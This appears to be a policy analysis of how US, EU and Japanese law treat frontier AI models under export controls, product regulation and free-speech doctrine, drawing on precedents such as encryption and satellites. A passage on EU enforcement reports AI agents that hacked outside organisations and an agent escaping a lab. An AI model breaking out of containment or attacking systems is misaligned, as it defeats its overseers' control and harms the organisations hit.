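The states have gone further than Congress. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026 and applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a safety framework, and must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model. Developers must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone faces imminent danger of death or serious injury. Large developers must also send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of models, which Executive Order 14409 does not cover. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

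California officials cannot block a release under this law. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The bill that legislators first passed in 2025 would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated changes that removed the ban.

The White House wants Congress to override state AI laws. Its proposal, summarised in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), had not become law by July. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but he cannot repeal them himself.

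The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by its benefits. The FTC could argue that a company acted unfairly by releasing a model with safeguards it knew to be broken, and could ask a judge for a temporary injunction. Such an injunction is the closest thing in ordinary law to an order stopping a domestic release. But the agency would need evidence of likely injury to consumers, and the people at risk from an AI-assisted hack often have no relationship with the company. The FTC has made companies delete algorithms built on improperly obtained data, but it has not tried to keep a frontier model off the market because of what the model can do.

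Other regulators have recall powers that cover some software. The road safety regulator can act against a car that a model steers, and the medical device regulator can act against a device that uses a model to read scans. No agency has a similar power over a general-purpose chatbot.

Lawsuits address harm only after it happens. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to bring product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's death, so courts will sometimes treat a chatbot app as a product. A hospital hacked by criminals using a model would have a harder case, because it would have to show that the model made a difference and that the developer should have foreseen the crime. The safety reports that California now requires might help, because they record what the company knew. The criminals themselves are much easier to pursue in court, and in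 Executive Order 14409 Trump told the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

### Foreign models in the American market

The government has stronger powers over a Chinese model sold in the United States than over an American one. Under rules based on a 2019 executive order, the Commerce Department can prohibit transactions in information technology designed or supplied by a company controlled by a "foreign adversary", such as China or Russia, if it finds an undue or unacceptable risk to national security. In 2024 the department used these rules to ban sales of the Russian company Kaspersky's antivirus software to Americans.

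Commerce could probably use the same power to ban a chatbot that a Chinese company runs for American customers. The company would argue that the emergency-powers statute behind the rules protects "informational materials." That argument helped TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, in 2020, when judges blocked Trump's first attempt to ban it. Congress responded in 2024 with a separate statute on apps under foreign adversary control, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025. That statute targets apps on which users share content with one another, so it would not clearly cover a chatbot.

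Open-weight models are harder to keep out. Commerce might ban American cloud companies from hosting a Chinese model, but it could do little about copies that people had already downloaded to their own machines.

### Ordering an American release to stop

Suppose an American developer refuses to let the government test its new model and announces that it will start selling the model to Americans the next morning. Executive Order 14409 gives officials no power to object, and a company that never signed the accord has broken no promise. The emergency-powers statute requires a foreign interest in the transaction, which a sale between Americans normally lacks. The President cannot rely on his constitutional powers alone either. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power.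 Mark and Scher conclude that Congress would need to delegate the authority for a licensing system for AI development.

Lutnick could write another export letter. His June letter stopped American customers from using Fable 5 only because Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign. A developer that checked nationality before launch could cut off foreign users and keep selling at home. An export control would then be less able to stop a release inside the United States, though it might still give officials some leverage, because the developer could lose the foreign engineers who maintain the model.

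If the developer kept the model for its own use, officials could do even less. A company can run a model internally to write code or do research, and no federal law requires it to tell the government that the model exists.

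## What happened when other technologies changed category?

Encryption software, commercial satellites and computer files for 3D-printed guns have all moved between the State Department's munitions list and the Commerce Department's dual-use list. Each move left the technology much the same but put its makers under a different agency, with different rules on publication and foreign customers.

### Encryption software

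Encryption software scrambles messages so that only someone with the right key can read them. Until 1996 the State Department controlled it as a munition, because American intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign messages. In the early 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, asked the department whether he could publish an encryption method he called Snuffle. Officials replied that he needed an arms export licence for both his academic paper and his source code, the human-readable text of a program. They dropped the claim about the paper in June 1995, after he sued.

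On 15 November 1996 President Clinton ordered the transfer of control over non-military encryption exports to the Commerce Department. He wrote in the White House's *Encryption Export Policy* (1996) that these exports could still endanger national security. But businesses and private citizens now used encryption widely, the market for it mattered to the American economy, and he thought Commerce could protect security well enough.

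Outsiders could not test that judgement. Export law normally required officials to consider whether foreign companies already sold comparable products. Clinton suspended that requirement for encryption in a companion order, the White House's *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (1996). His stated reason was that arguing about foreign availability in public or in court would reveal classified information.

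At first the move made little practical difference. In *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996), the Bureau of Export Administration, now the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), imposed "new combined national security and foreign policy controls". Exporters still needed a licence for nearly every country, the Justice Department gained a vote on applications, and the usual exclusion for published material did not apply. Putting source code on a website that foreigners could reach counted as an export, although anyone could send the same code abroad in a printed book. Clinton reasoned that the government was controlling the software because of what it did, regardless of any information it conveyed.

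Bernstein therefore added the Commerce Department to his lawsuit and won against it too. In the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), two of three appeal judges held that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. They ruled that the licensing rules were a prior restraint because they let the government decide in advance who could publish. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. They could also delay an application indefinitely by referring it to the President, and no court could review a refusal.

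The full court withdrew the ruling in September 1999 to rehear the case, and the government changed the rules before the rehearing. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too burdensome, but a judge ended the case in 2003 because Bernstein lacked standing to sue.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, brought a similar case. The Commerce Department had told him he could export a printed chapter of his textbook but would need a licence to export an electronic copy if it contained controlled code. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, and that judges should consider what the code does when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it. The court sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether the controls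 were lawful, because the rules had changed by then.

The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* took effect on 14 January 2000. The new rules let companies sell encryption of any strength to non-government customers almost anywhere after a technical review, and sell retail products to foreign governments as well. Programmers could post freely available source code online if they emailed the bureau its web address. Embargoes on countries such as Cuba and Iran stayed in place.

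Lawsuits were probably only part of the reason the administration relaxed its controls on encryption exports. It had already begun relaxing them in 1998, before the appeal ruling, and the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* records criticism of the 1999 draft rules from companies and privacy groups. The 1996 change of category mattered less than this later change in licensing policy, which was made without reclassifying encryption again.

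Officials could not simply copy the 1996 rules for a hosted AI model. Those rules treated putting software online as an export because foreigners could download it. A customer using an API downloads no model, so even that unusually broad definition would not cover API access. Enforcement would be easier, though, because a provider can cut off access by closing an account, which is impossible once someone has downloaded the software. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, observes that controls on digital goods have historically fared far worse than controls on physical ones, but that record is a poor guide to hosted models for the same reason.

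### Commercial satellites

Satellites moved in the opposite direction. By 1996 the Bush and Clinton administrations had transferred most commercial communications satellites to Commerce, and American manufacturers were launching some of them cheaply on Chinese rockets. In February 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying a satellite built by the American company Loral crashed just after launch. Engineers from Loral and its competitor Hughes helped review the Chinese investigation, and critics in Congress said the engineers' advice could also make Chinese missiles more reliable.

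In a defence act signed in October 1998, Congress put satellites and their parts back on the Munitions List from March 1999 and took away the President's power to move satellites off it again. Congress acted before the House committee investigating the affair, chaired by Christopher Cox, had finished its report. Loral and Hughes later paid large civil settlements.

Manufacturers now needed State Department approval to sell ordinary components, or even to discuss technical details with insurers and customers in allied countries. A single American part could bring a European satellite under the arms rules. The French manufacturer Alcatel responded by advertising satellites free of controlled American parts, and China launched several of them.

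The Aerospace Industries Association, which represents the manufacturers, said that the American share of world satellite exports fell from 73% in 1995 to 25% in 2005. It estimated that the controls cost $21 billion in lost revenue between 1999 and 2009.

Those figures probably overstate how much of the fall the controls caused. The comparison starts three years before Congress acted, when American companies were unusually dominant. Satellite orders also collapsed after the telecommunications crash of 2000, and European manufacturers were improving anyway. In a Commerce Department survey published in 2014, space companies attributed roughly $1 billion to $2 billion of lost sales between 2009 and 2012 to export controls. That is far less per year than the association's estimate, though the survey covers a later period, when some foreign customers may have given up asking American suppliers.

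Returning satellites to Commerce Department control took fifteen years. In 2012 the Defense and State departments reported that removing most commercial communications satellites from the Munitions List would not harm national security. Congress restored the President's power to move them in January 2013, and the two departments transferred most commercial satellites to Commerce in 2014. The ban on exporting them to China remained.

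The market figures are the most useful part of this history for AI, but they do not apply directly. A satellite lasts about fifteen years, whereas a software company can often switch to another model in days. An American developer could therefore lose customers much faster under a ban on foreign access, and could also regain them faster once the ban ended.

The legal comparison is weaker. The arms rules covered the satellite and engineering help with it, but in practice a foreign broadcaster could rent capacity on an American-owned satellite without an arms licence. API access is more like renting that capacity than buying a satellite. But a model, unlike a satellite, can answer technical questions.

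### Files for 3D-printed guns

At the end of 2012 Defense Distributed, a Texas company run by Cody Wilson, posted files for 3D-printing guns. The State Department told the company that posting them online was an export of technical data and advised it to take them down. The company sued in 2015. Government lawyers argued that terrorists or embargoed countries could use the files to make guns that metal detectors would miss, and two courts refused to suspend the export controls.

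In April 2018 the government's lawyers were still defending the controls, but later that month they agreed to a tentative settlement. On 27 July the department announced a "temporary modification" of the Munitions List and sent Wilson a letter approving the files for unlimited distribution. Eight states and the District of Columbia sued three days later.

In *State of Washington et al v. United States Department of State* (2019), Judge Robert Lasnik of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington struck down both documents. The department had not given Congress the required 30 days' notice, considered the effect on world peace and national security, or explained why it had abandoned its earlier findings.

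Its lawyers relied on a Defense Department view that small-calibre guns gave the United States no critical military advantage and were already widely available. That argument is reasonable for hunting rifles, but it does not address plastic guns that security equipment cannot detect. The ruling may have come too late, because the company claimed to have published the files as soon as it received the letter.

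The government then followed the formal procedure. In January 2020 the State and Commerce departments published rules moving most non-automatic and semi-automatic firearms to Commerce. Commerce does not normally control published information, but it made an exception for files that a machine can use directly to make a gun, which stay controlled even if someone posts them online. The states sued again and won an injunction covering the files. In April 2021 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, overturned the injunction by two votes to one, holding that Congress had barred courts from reviewing either department's rule.

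The 2020 exception is probably the best existing model for controlling open-weight AI. BIS loses its authority over weights once a developer publishes them, but it could write a similar exception for weights above some threshold. Courts might have little power to review that rule on non-constitutional grounds. Deciding which weights to cover would be harder than deciding which gun files to cover, because a gun file has one obvious purpose.

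The exception would have no effect on a hosted model, because the developer does not post the weights. If a chatbot wrote a printable gun file for a foreign user, the ordinary rules would already apply, because the private reply would not count as published information.

### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1979 *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, planned to print an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Its author, Howard Morland, had no access to secret documents and had pieced the design together from public sources and interviews. The government asked a federal judge to stop publication, arguing that the article contained restricted data, which the Atomic Energy Act makes secret no matter who produces it.

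The judge in *United States v. The Progressive* granted the order blocking publication. In 1971 the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not met the heavy burden that a prior restraint requires. The judge thought a hydrogen bomb design was dangerous enough for the government to meet that burden.

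Before an appeal court could rule, a newspaper, the *Press Connection*, published a letter containing much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* printed the article. Mark and Scher point out that no higher court has ruled on whether the government can enforce this kind of secrecy against a publisher. The case is therefore weak authority for stopping a release, and it shows that an order against one publisher achieves little when others can work out the same facts.

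The judge had a finished article in front of him and could compare it with the government's secrets. A hosted model writes a new answer to each question, so a court would have no fixed text to examine. A court could order a provider to block a particular subject, which would restrict much less speech than banning the whole service. But if a rival's open-weight model gave the same answers, the order would be as futile as the 1979 order.

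### Are weights, code and outputs protected speech?

Whichever export list a model is on, the First Amendment limits what the government can do to it only if a court accepts that supplying the model involves speech. The Supreme Court has not decided this for software or AI outputs. Mark and Scher analyse the parts of a model separately.

They think the First Amendment probably protects the code that developers write to train and run a model, because engineers read it, discuss it and learn from it, though they expect less protection for a company's commercial code than for academic work. They think the amendment probably does not protect weights, which are up to trillions of numbers that instruct a machine and that nobody reads one by one. They compare weights to machine-readable object code, which they say the Ninth Circuit refused to protect in Bernstein's case.

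The comparison with object code is the weakest part of the argument, because the judges wrote that they had "no opinion" on object code. Snuffle did not involve it, and neither side had given evidence about whether cryptographers use it to express ideas. The judges did reject the claim that a text loses protection because a computer can act on it.

A developer could extend that reasoning to model weights. Researchers publish weights so that others can study a model, reproduce results and test claims about it, so a company might be able to show that weights serve the same purpose in AI research as source code does in cryptography. Mark and Scher also report a broader objection, that courts cannot separate a language model's function from expression because its function is to produce expression.

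Their conclusion about weights still seems more likely than not to be right. Publishing a file that lets others do research is different from stating an idea, and nobody can read an idea from the numbers in the file. But the conclusion rests on that argument, and no court ruling supports it.

The case for protecting a model's outputs as speech is stronger. Mark and Scher doubt that courts will give a model speech rights of its own, but they expect courts to protect text that a person uses a model to write. The Supreme Court has also protected Americans' right to receive speech, even foreign propaganda.

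First Amendment protection would not prevent regulation. A rule that applies regardless of what people say must serve an important public interest, while one aimed at particular subjects, such as weapons instructions, must meet a stricter test. The Supreme Court found the stricter test met in 2010, when it upheld a ban on training terrorist groups in peaceful skills such as conflict resolution, without requiring proof that an attack was imminent. Mark and Scher also note that since the Bernstein case, courts have usually upheld limits on software because of what it does, including in a prosecution over the export of nuclear simulation software.

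The Ninth Circuit also said that a licence to speak is acceptable only if officials decide within a short fixed time and the applicant can quickly get a judge to review a refusal. Lutnick's June 2026 letter to Anthropic had no end date and set no criteria for a licence, and the statute allows very little court review. If a court had treated the service as speech, the letter would have been very hard to defend. Calling it a restriction on foreigners would not have fully answered the objection, because the judges in Bernstein's case held that cutting a speaker off from a foreign audience also raises First Amendment concerns.

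Anthropic would have struggled to make Bernstein's argument. He wanted to publish fewer than four pages of code he had written, whereas Anthropic keeps its weights secret and sells answers. Its best claim would have been about the answers and the people who use them. Its American customers could have made a similar claim, but the government would have replied that Lutnick never ordered Anthropic to cut them off.

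## How does EU law divide military, dual-use and civilian AI?

The European Union's powers over AI are strongest within its own market. This is almost the reverse of the United States, where officials can act fastest when a technology crosses a border and have few powers over its sale at home. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can test a commercial model, ask its developer to take it off the European market, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover if it refuses. The EU has a common list for dual-use exports, but national authorities issue the licences. Each of the 27 member states makes its own decisions on arms.

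### What the AI Act leaves out

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, does not apply to AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" (*Article 2*, reprinted by Mishcon de Reya). This exemption can cover few frontier models, because their developers also sell them to civilians.

Under *Recital 24*, part of the EU AI Act's official explanation, the Act still covers a product sold for both military and civilian purposes. If the French developer Mistral sells one model to banks and to the defence ministry, the Commission keeps its powers over that model, but the Act does not cover the ministry's own military use. If a police force borrows a system built for soldiers, the Act applies to that use and the police must make sure the system complies.

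It is less clear whether the military exclusion covers a model that a developer supplies only to an army. The exclusion covers "AI systems", and the Act treats a model as a component that becomes a system when someone adds other parts, such as a user interface. Read literally, the exclusion would never apply to a model on its own. A defence ministry would argue, probably successfully, that such a model never reaches the market the Act regulates, and that the same clause leaves national security to the member states.

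The line between national security and ordinary policing is less clear, because an interior ministry may use the same model for both. According to an essay on Verfassungsblog, a site for constitutional lawyers, the Act's national security exclusion may conflict with the case law of the EU's Court of Justice. In 2020 the court held that EU law applied even when governments ordered telecoms companies to keep customers' data for national security reasons. A government that cited national security to exempt a commercial developer from the Act would have to contend with that ruling.

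### How a model comes to carry "systemic risk"

The Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model is in this class if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes if its training took more than 10^25 operations. This threshold is a tenth of the one in California's law and in the abandoned US entry for model weights. Today's frontier models are well above the EU threshold.

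A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Officials can therefore hear about a model while it is still in training, which no US federal law guarantees. The notification rule probably doesn't help with a model a company never intends to sell in Europe. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a developer may argue that its model is an exception, but must prove it.

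The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, using the criteria in *Annex XIII*, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya. These include the number of parameters, the training data and the computing power. An excerpt from the data protection firm DATUREX also lists benchmark results, autonomy, the tools the model can use and the number of users. The law presumes that a model has a large impact on the market once 10,000 registered European businesses have access to it. The Commission says in its FAQ that autonomy or tool use can be decisive. This matters for small distilled models, which can be skilled at hacking without much computing power of their own.

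A model's military value is not on the list, though officials could consider the abilities behind it through the benchmark results. A developer can ask for a reassessment six months after a designation if it has new reasons.

The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk. It is unclear whether it has published one or designated any model on its own initiative. This hardly matters for the largest models, because their developers' duties don't depend on a designation.

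Those developers have to test their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the models against theft, according to Mishcon de Reya's reprint of the duties. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, offensive hacking and loss of control over AI among these risks. The EU therefore addresses weapons risks through product regulation, and the rules apply even if a developer has made nothing resembling a weapon.

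### Testing, recalls and fines

The duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began on 2 August 2026. Amendments known as the Digital Omnibus came into force six days earlier, according to Cooley. They postponed the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring, but did not change the date for general-purpose models. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models already on sale before August 2025 into compliance. Few frontier models benefit from this extra time, because companies replace them quickly.

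The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, would normally start with a request for information. If the answers are insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or have the Commission appoint outside experts to do so. Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission request source code as well as access over the internet.

Under *Article 93*, the European Commission may then request that a developer "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". The developer can try to avoid this by offering commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding. Anthropic's promises to the Commerce Department in June 2026 have no comparable legal form.

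The AI Act words its recall power as a "request", but a developer that refuses can be fined. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. (The Act's better-known 7% ceiling is for practices that it bans outright.) Christoph (2026) calculates in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that 3% would be more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. Article 101 also applies the 3% cap to developers who withhold information or access, although Christoph gives a cap of 1% for them.

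A company facing a Commission fine has protections that Anthropic did not have in June. The Commission has to send the company its preliminary findings and let it respond before imposing the fine, and the Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The process is slow, so a developer could keep selling a dangerous model while the Commission prepared its findings. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, allows urgent interim measures against a company under investigation, but the AI Act's articles on general-purpose models have no equivalent. The Commission's power also covers only the EU market, so it could take a French model off that market but could not prevent its sale in Brazil.

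### The first investigations

On 31 July, before the Commission's powers took effect, Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that officials were talking to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had broken into outside organisations. On 24 August, the AI Office sent its first formal information requests, with extra questions for models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

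When a journalist asked the Commission about OpenAI's agents in September, its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that "in extreme cases" it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A month later, Euronews reported that the Commission was investigating both companies (2026, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*). They had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office thought these were insufficient (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

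Constantin also reports lawyers' objection that the Act's research exemption puts testing outside the Commission's authority. The Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. An agent that escapes from a laboratory has reached the real world, but its developer could argue that it never intended to test the agent there.

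The Commission's best reply is that a company already selling such models must assess systemic risks from their "development" as well as their use. That duty probably justifies asking how the company contains its models, but it is weaker support for fining the company over the escape of a model it had never released. If the escaped model was already on sale, the exemption would be little help to the company.

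The Commission also has limited capacity. Its AI Office has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in the safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Christoph cites a recommendation that the EU have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models alone by 2030.

### Exports of dual-use AI

The Dual-Use Regulation of 2021 applies directly in every member state. Its Annex I lists more than 1,800 items that exporters need a licence to send outside the EU. In 2024 national authorities authorised €77.6 billion of trade and refused 487 transactions, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) on dual-use exports.

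Annex I covers "neural computers" and neural-network chips but has no entry for general-purpose AI models. The latest update took effect on 20 November 2026. *Check your material master*, a summary by the trade-software company AEB, lists chip-making equipment, integrated circuits and a ceramic powder among the additions, but no AI models.

The Commission can't add an entry for model weights to Annex I without a commitment from governments, because the annex follows what they agree in international regimes such as the Wassenaar Arrangement. A July report from the Commission shows that it had used its power to amend the regulation's annexes seven times by December 2025. Six of the changes updated the list in line with the regimes or with extra commitments that member states had made as Wassenaar members, and the other removed Russia from a set of simplified licences.

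If there were such an entry, the regulation's definition of export would be broad enough to cover downloads. It includes making software or technology available in electronic form to people outside the EU, so a company could export a file by putting it on a server they can access. It is less certain whether the definition covers a hosted model. A licensing authority could say that the company makes the software available to a customer in Dubai by letting him operate the model. The company would answer that he receives only the text the model produces. In 2024, national experts in the Commission's coordination group were still discussing electronic transfers of technology and who counts as the exporter.

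The EU has no general deemed export rule. A developer in Paris could give a Chinese engineer who lives there access to controlled weights without an export licence, though separate rules on technical assistance may apply to temporary visitors. This avoids the problem that made the June letter so disruptive for Anthropic's staff.

Like the US rules, Annex I exempts software and technology that are already in the public domain, but a national authority may still require a licence for first publication. In 2012 the Dutch government made the virologist Ron Fouchier obtain an export licence before publishing research on how the H5N1 flu virus could spread between mammals. A district court agreed in 2013 that he needed one, but an appeal court set that ruling aside two years later without deciding whether he did. If governments listed model weights, a national authority could try to require a licence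 for an open release.

### Catch-all controls and national lists

If an item is not on the control list, officials have to rely on its intended use. Under Article 4 of the regulation, a national authority can tell an exporter that an unlisted item needs a licence because it may be meant for weapons of mass destruction, or for military use in a country under an arms embargo. This is the EU's nearest equivalent to an is-informed letter. It would be very hard to base a worldwide ban like Lutnick's on this power, because most countries are not under an embargo. It is unclear whether the military-use rule covers even China, since the EU's arms embargo on China dates from a political declaration in 1989, and the regulation refers to embargoes in formal legal acts.

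An exporter that knows of such a use has to notify the authority. Member states may also require a licence when the exporter only has grounds for suspicion. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Information Note* (2026) shows that 15 states have done so and Belgium has in part, while France, Germany and the Netherlands have not. Suspicion about a foreign buyer can therefore trigger a licence requirement for an Italian developer but not for a French one.

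Article 5 covers unlisted surveillance tools that may help a government with internal repression or serious violations of human rights. Only nine states, and parts of Belgium, have extended it to cases where the exporter only suspects such use. The regulation defines these tools as items specially designed for covert surveillance, so a general-purpose model would rarely qualify, even if a secret police force would find it useful, but a product built on the model to read dissidents' messages might qualify.

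Under Article 9, a government can also write its own control list on grounds of public security or human rights. Other governments can then require licences for the same items under Article 10, so one country's controls can spread without an EU-wide vote. The compilation the Commission published in July 2026 has lists from Spain, the Netherlands and Finland, which cover chips, chip-making equipment, quantum computers and surveillance systems, among other things. *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (Lester, 2026) includes no AI models in its summary of these lists.

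National lists are probably the easiest way for a European government to control model weights, because other governments don't have to agree. But a control in one country does little if a developer can export the same weights from another.

The Commission has been evaluating the dual-use regulation as a whole since June 2026, and its public consultation closed on 15 October, according to MLex's *European Commission seeks feedback on dual-use export controls* (2026). The European Commission's *Report highlights EU’s continued efforts to improve effective control of exports* (2026) describes the aim as finding shortcomings and drawing lessons. Any amendment would still have to go through the EU's legislative process.

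### Military goods and Article 346

Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets a member state take measures in the arms trade that it considers necessary to protect its essential security interests. This right covers products on a list that governments drew up in 1958 and can change only unanimously. A member state may also withhold information if disclosure would harm its essential security interests.

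For arms exports, governments use a newer Common Military List. They assess applications against eight shared criteria and inform each other of refusals, but each government decides for itself. Companies that disagree with a decision have to go to national courts, because the Court of Justice has very little jurisdiction over EU foreign policy.

The Common Military List includes software specially designed or modified for offensive military cyber operations. A model that a company had adapted to help an army break into enemy networks would probably be covered, but a general-purpose model would not be, even if it were just as good at the task.

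A government could try to treat the general-purpose model as a weapon anyway, but the Court of Justice reads Article 346 narrowly. In a 2012 case about a turntable that the Finnish military bought for electromagnetic measurements, the court held that an item with civilian uses qualifies only if its own characteristics show that it was specially designed or substantially modified for military purposes, a test few commercial models would meet.

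If a government did succeed, it would affect transfers within the EU as well as exports from it. Most dual-use items move freely between member states, but a 2009 directive generally requires a licence to move military goods between them. A French developer might need permission from Paris to copy its model to a data centre in Frankfurt, even though Germany could classify an equivalent model made in Munich differently.

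The AI Act's military exclusion depends on what a company sells a model for, so listing the model as military would not by itself end the Commission's role. But if the government also stopped all civilian sales, the exclusion would probably apply. The Commission would then lose its right to test the model and fine the developer, and other EU governments would have no vote on what happened to the model.

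National control is reasonable because governments have intelligence services that can judge a hacking tool against secret evidence, and the Commission has nothing comparable. But one state's decision cannot bind the other 26, which may have companies selling similar models.

### A French model with serious hacking skills

Suppose a developer in Paris trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and sells access to it in Europe and elsewhere. Its testers find that the model can discover and exploit unknown flaws in the software that runs power stations. The company thinks its filters are good enough and keeps selling access.

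The Commission would already have the developer's notification. It could ask for the test results and then examine the model, bringing in outside experts if necessary. Most likely, the company would commit to limiting the hacking functions to vetted customers, and the Commission would make that commitment binding throughout the EU. If the company refused, the Commission could request a restriction and start proceedings for a fine. That could take months, and the company could contest the fine in court.

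The French government could do little about sales in Germany. It would have more power over exports if a customer outside the EU wanted its own copy of the weights. France could use an Article 4 notice if the buyer was connected to the Russian military, but not if it was an ordinary company in Dubai. To control a sale to the Dubai company, France would have to add the model to its national list on grounds of public security. Italy could then apply the same control to copies leaving Italian servers. The listing might also stop a customer in Dubai from using the model over the internet, depending on the unsettled meaning of "making available".

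Even in an emergency, neither authority would have the power to act as quickly as Lutnick did with his letter. The closest European precedent comes from privacy law. In March 2023 the Italian data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks. The authority could act quickly because it suspected breaches of data protection rules. It would not have those grounds against a model that was dangerous only because it was good at hacking.

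If the developer were in California instead, the Commission would have the same powers over European sales, but France could only control exports of copies held on French servers. European customers would also be exposed to decisions in Washington, as they were in June.

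## How does Japanese law divide them?

Japanese companies and public bodies mostly use frontier models built in the United States, so US government decisions affect them much as they affect Europeans. Japanese law gives the government strong powers over technology leaving the country but very few over foreign models sold inside it. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) licenses exports of both weapons and dual-use items, and the Cabinet sets the arms export policy that METI applies. The Cabinet Office administers the 2025 AI law, which has no penalties, and a separate economic security law.

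### One list for weapons and dual-use items

METI's licensing powers come from the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act. METI's *Update on Japan's Export Controls* (2025) explains that the act provides the framework, Cabinet orders name the controlled goods and technologies, and ministerial orders give the specifications. The control list has sixteen rows. Row 1 covers weapons, and rows 2 to 4 cover items useful for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and missiles. Most of the other rows cover dual-use items taken from the Wassenaar Arrangement. Row 16 is the catch-all for unlisted items.

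When a technology stops being classified as a munition in the United States, licensing moves from the State Department to the Commerce Department. In Japan, METI would still license it, under a different row of the control list.

No row of Japan's export control list covers general-purpose AI models. According to Thomson Reuters' *Japan updates export control regulations* (2025), the additions that took effect in February 2026 were equipment for making peptides, certain metal powders and a type of reprogrammable electronic module. METI could add model weights without waiting for other countries to agree. In 2023 it added 23 types of chip-making equipment on its own initiative, and the controls took effect about four months after it announced them.

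A loose term such as "advanced" in an entry for AI models could expose developers to mistaken arrests and charges, as happened with export controls on spray dryers. In 2020 Tokyo police arrested three men from Ohkawara Kakohki, a spray dryer maker, for exporting machines that could supposedly help make biological weapons. The case depended on the word "sterilisation" in METI's rules, which the police read to cover more than the international text the rules were meant to follow. One of the men died before prosecutors dropped the charges, and the Tokyo High Court later held that the investigation had been unlawful. METI changed the word to "disinfection" in November 2025.

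### Foreign staff and the catch-all

Japan's deemed export rule depends on residence, whereas the American one depends on nationality. A foreign engineer counts as a resident once she starts work at an office in Japan. In May 2022 METI clarified that giving controlled technology to a resident can still need a licence if that person is under strong foreign influence. That category covers people who work under the direction of a foreign government or company, receive at least a quarter of their income from a foreign government, or act on a foreign government's instructions. It can include Japanese citizens, but it normally wouldn't include a Canadian engineer at a Tokyo developer. A control on weights would therefore probably not shut out a developer's own staff, whereas the June letter did so at Anthropic.

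An exporter needs a licence for an unlisted item if it knows that the buyer will use the item for weapons, if the buyer's background raises concern, or if METI notifies it that it must apply. Until October 2025, the first two tests applied mainly to weapons of mass destruction. METI widened them after Japanese machine tools and electronic components were found in Russia's conventional weapons. The wider tests apply only to goods with a high risk of military use, which the law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune (2025) calls "core items". METI's examples include machine tools, integrated circuits and navigation equipment, but not AI models.

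The same amendment extended METI's notices to exports bound for 27 friendly countries, including the United States, Britain and most large EU members. Anderson Mori & Tomotsune attribute this to reports that goods were passing through such countries on their way to Russia.

### Could METI send a letter like Lutnick's?

METI's notice works much like an American is-informed letter, and it can now cover exports to friendly countries as well as hostile ones. If a Japanese developer planned to send its model weights to a suspicious buyer in Dubai or Paris, a notice could stop the transfer until METI had reviewed it.

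The catch-all would be a poor basis for cutting off every foreigner, because it concerns the risk that an item will help someone develop, make or use weapons. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's concern about foreign military intelligence would not fit it easily, since a spy agency's use of a chatbot to find software flaws is not obviously a weapons programme. Row 16 covers technology for designing, making or using goods, so METI would also have to connect the model to some product. It could plausibly argue that weights are technology for using the computers that run them, but that would stretch a rule written with manufacturing in mind.

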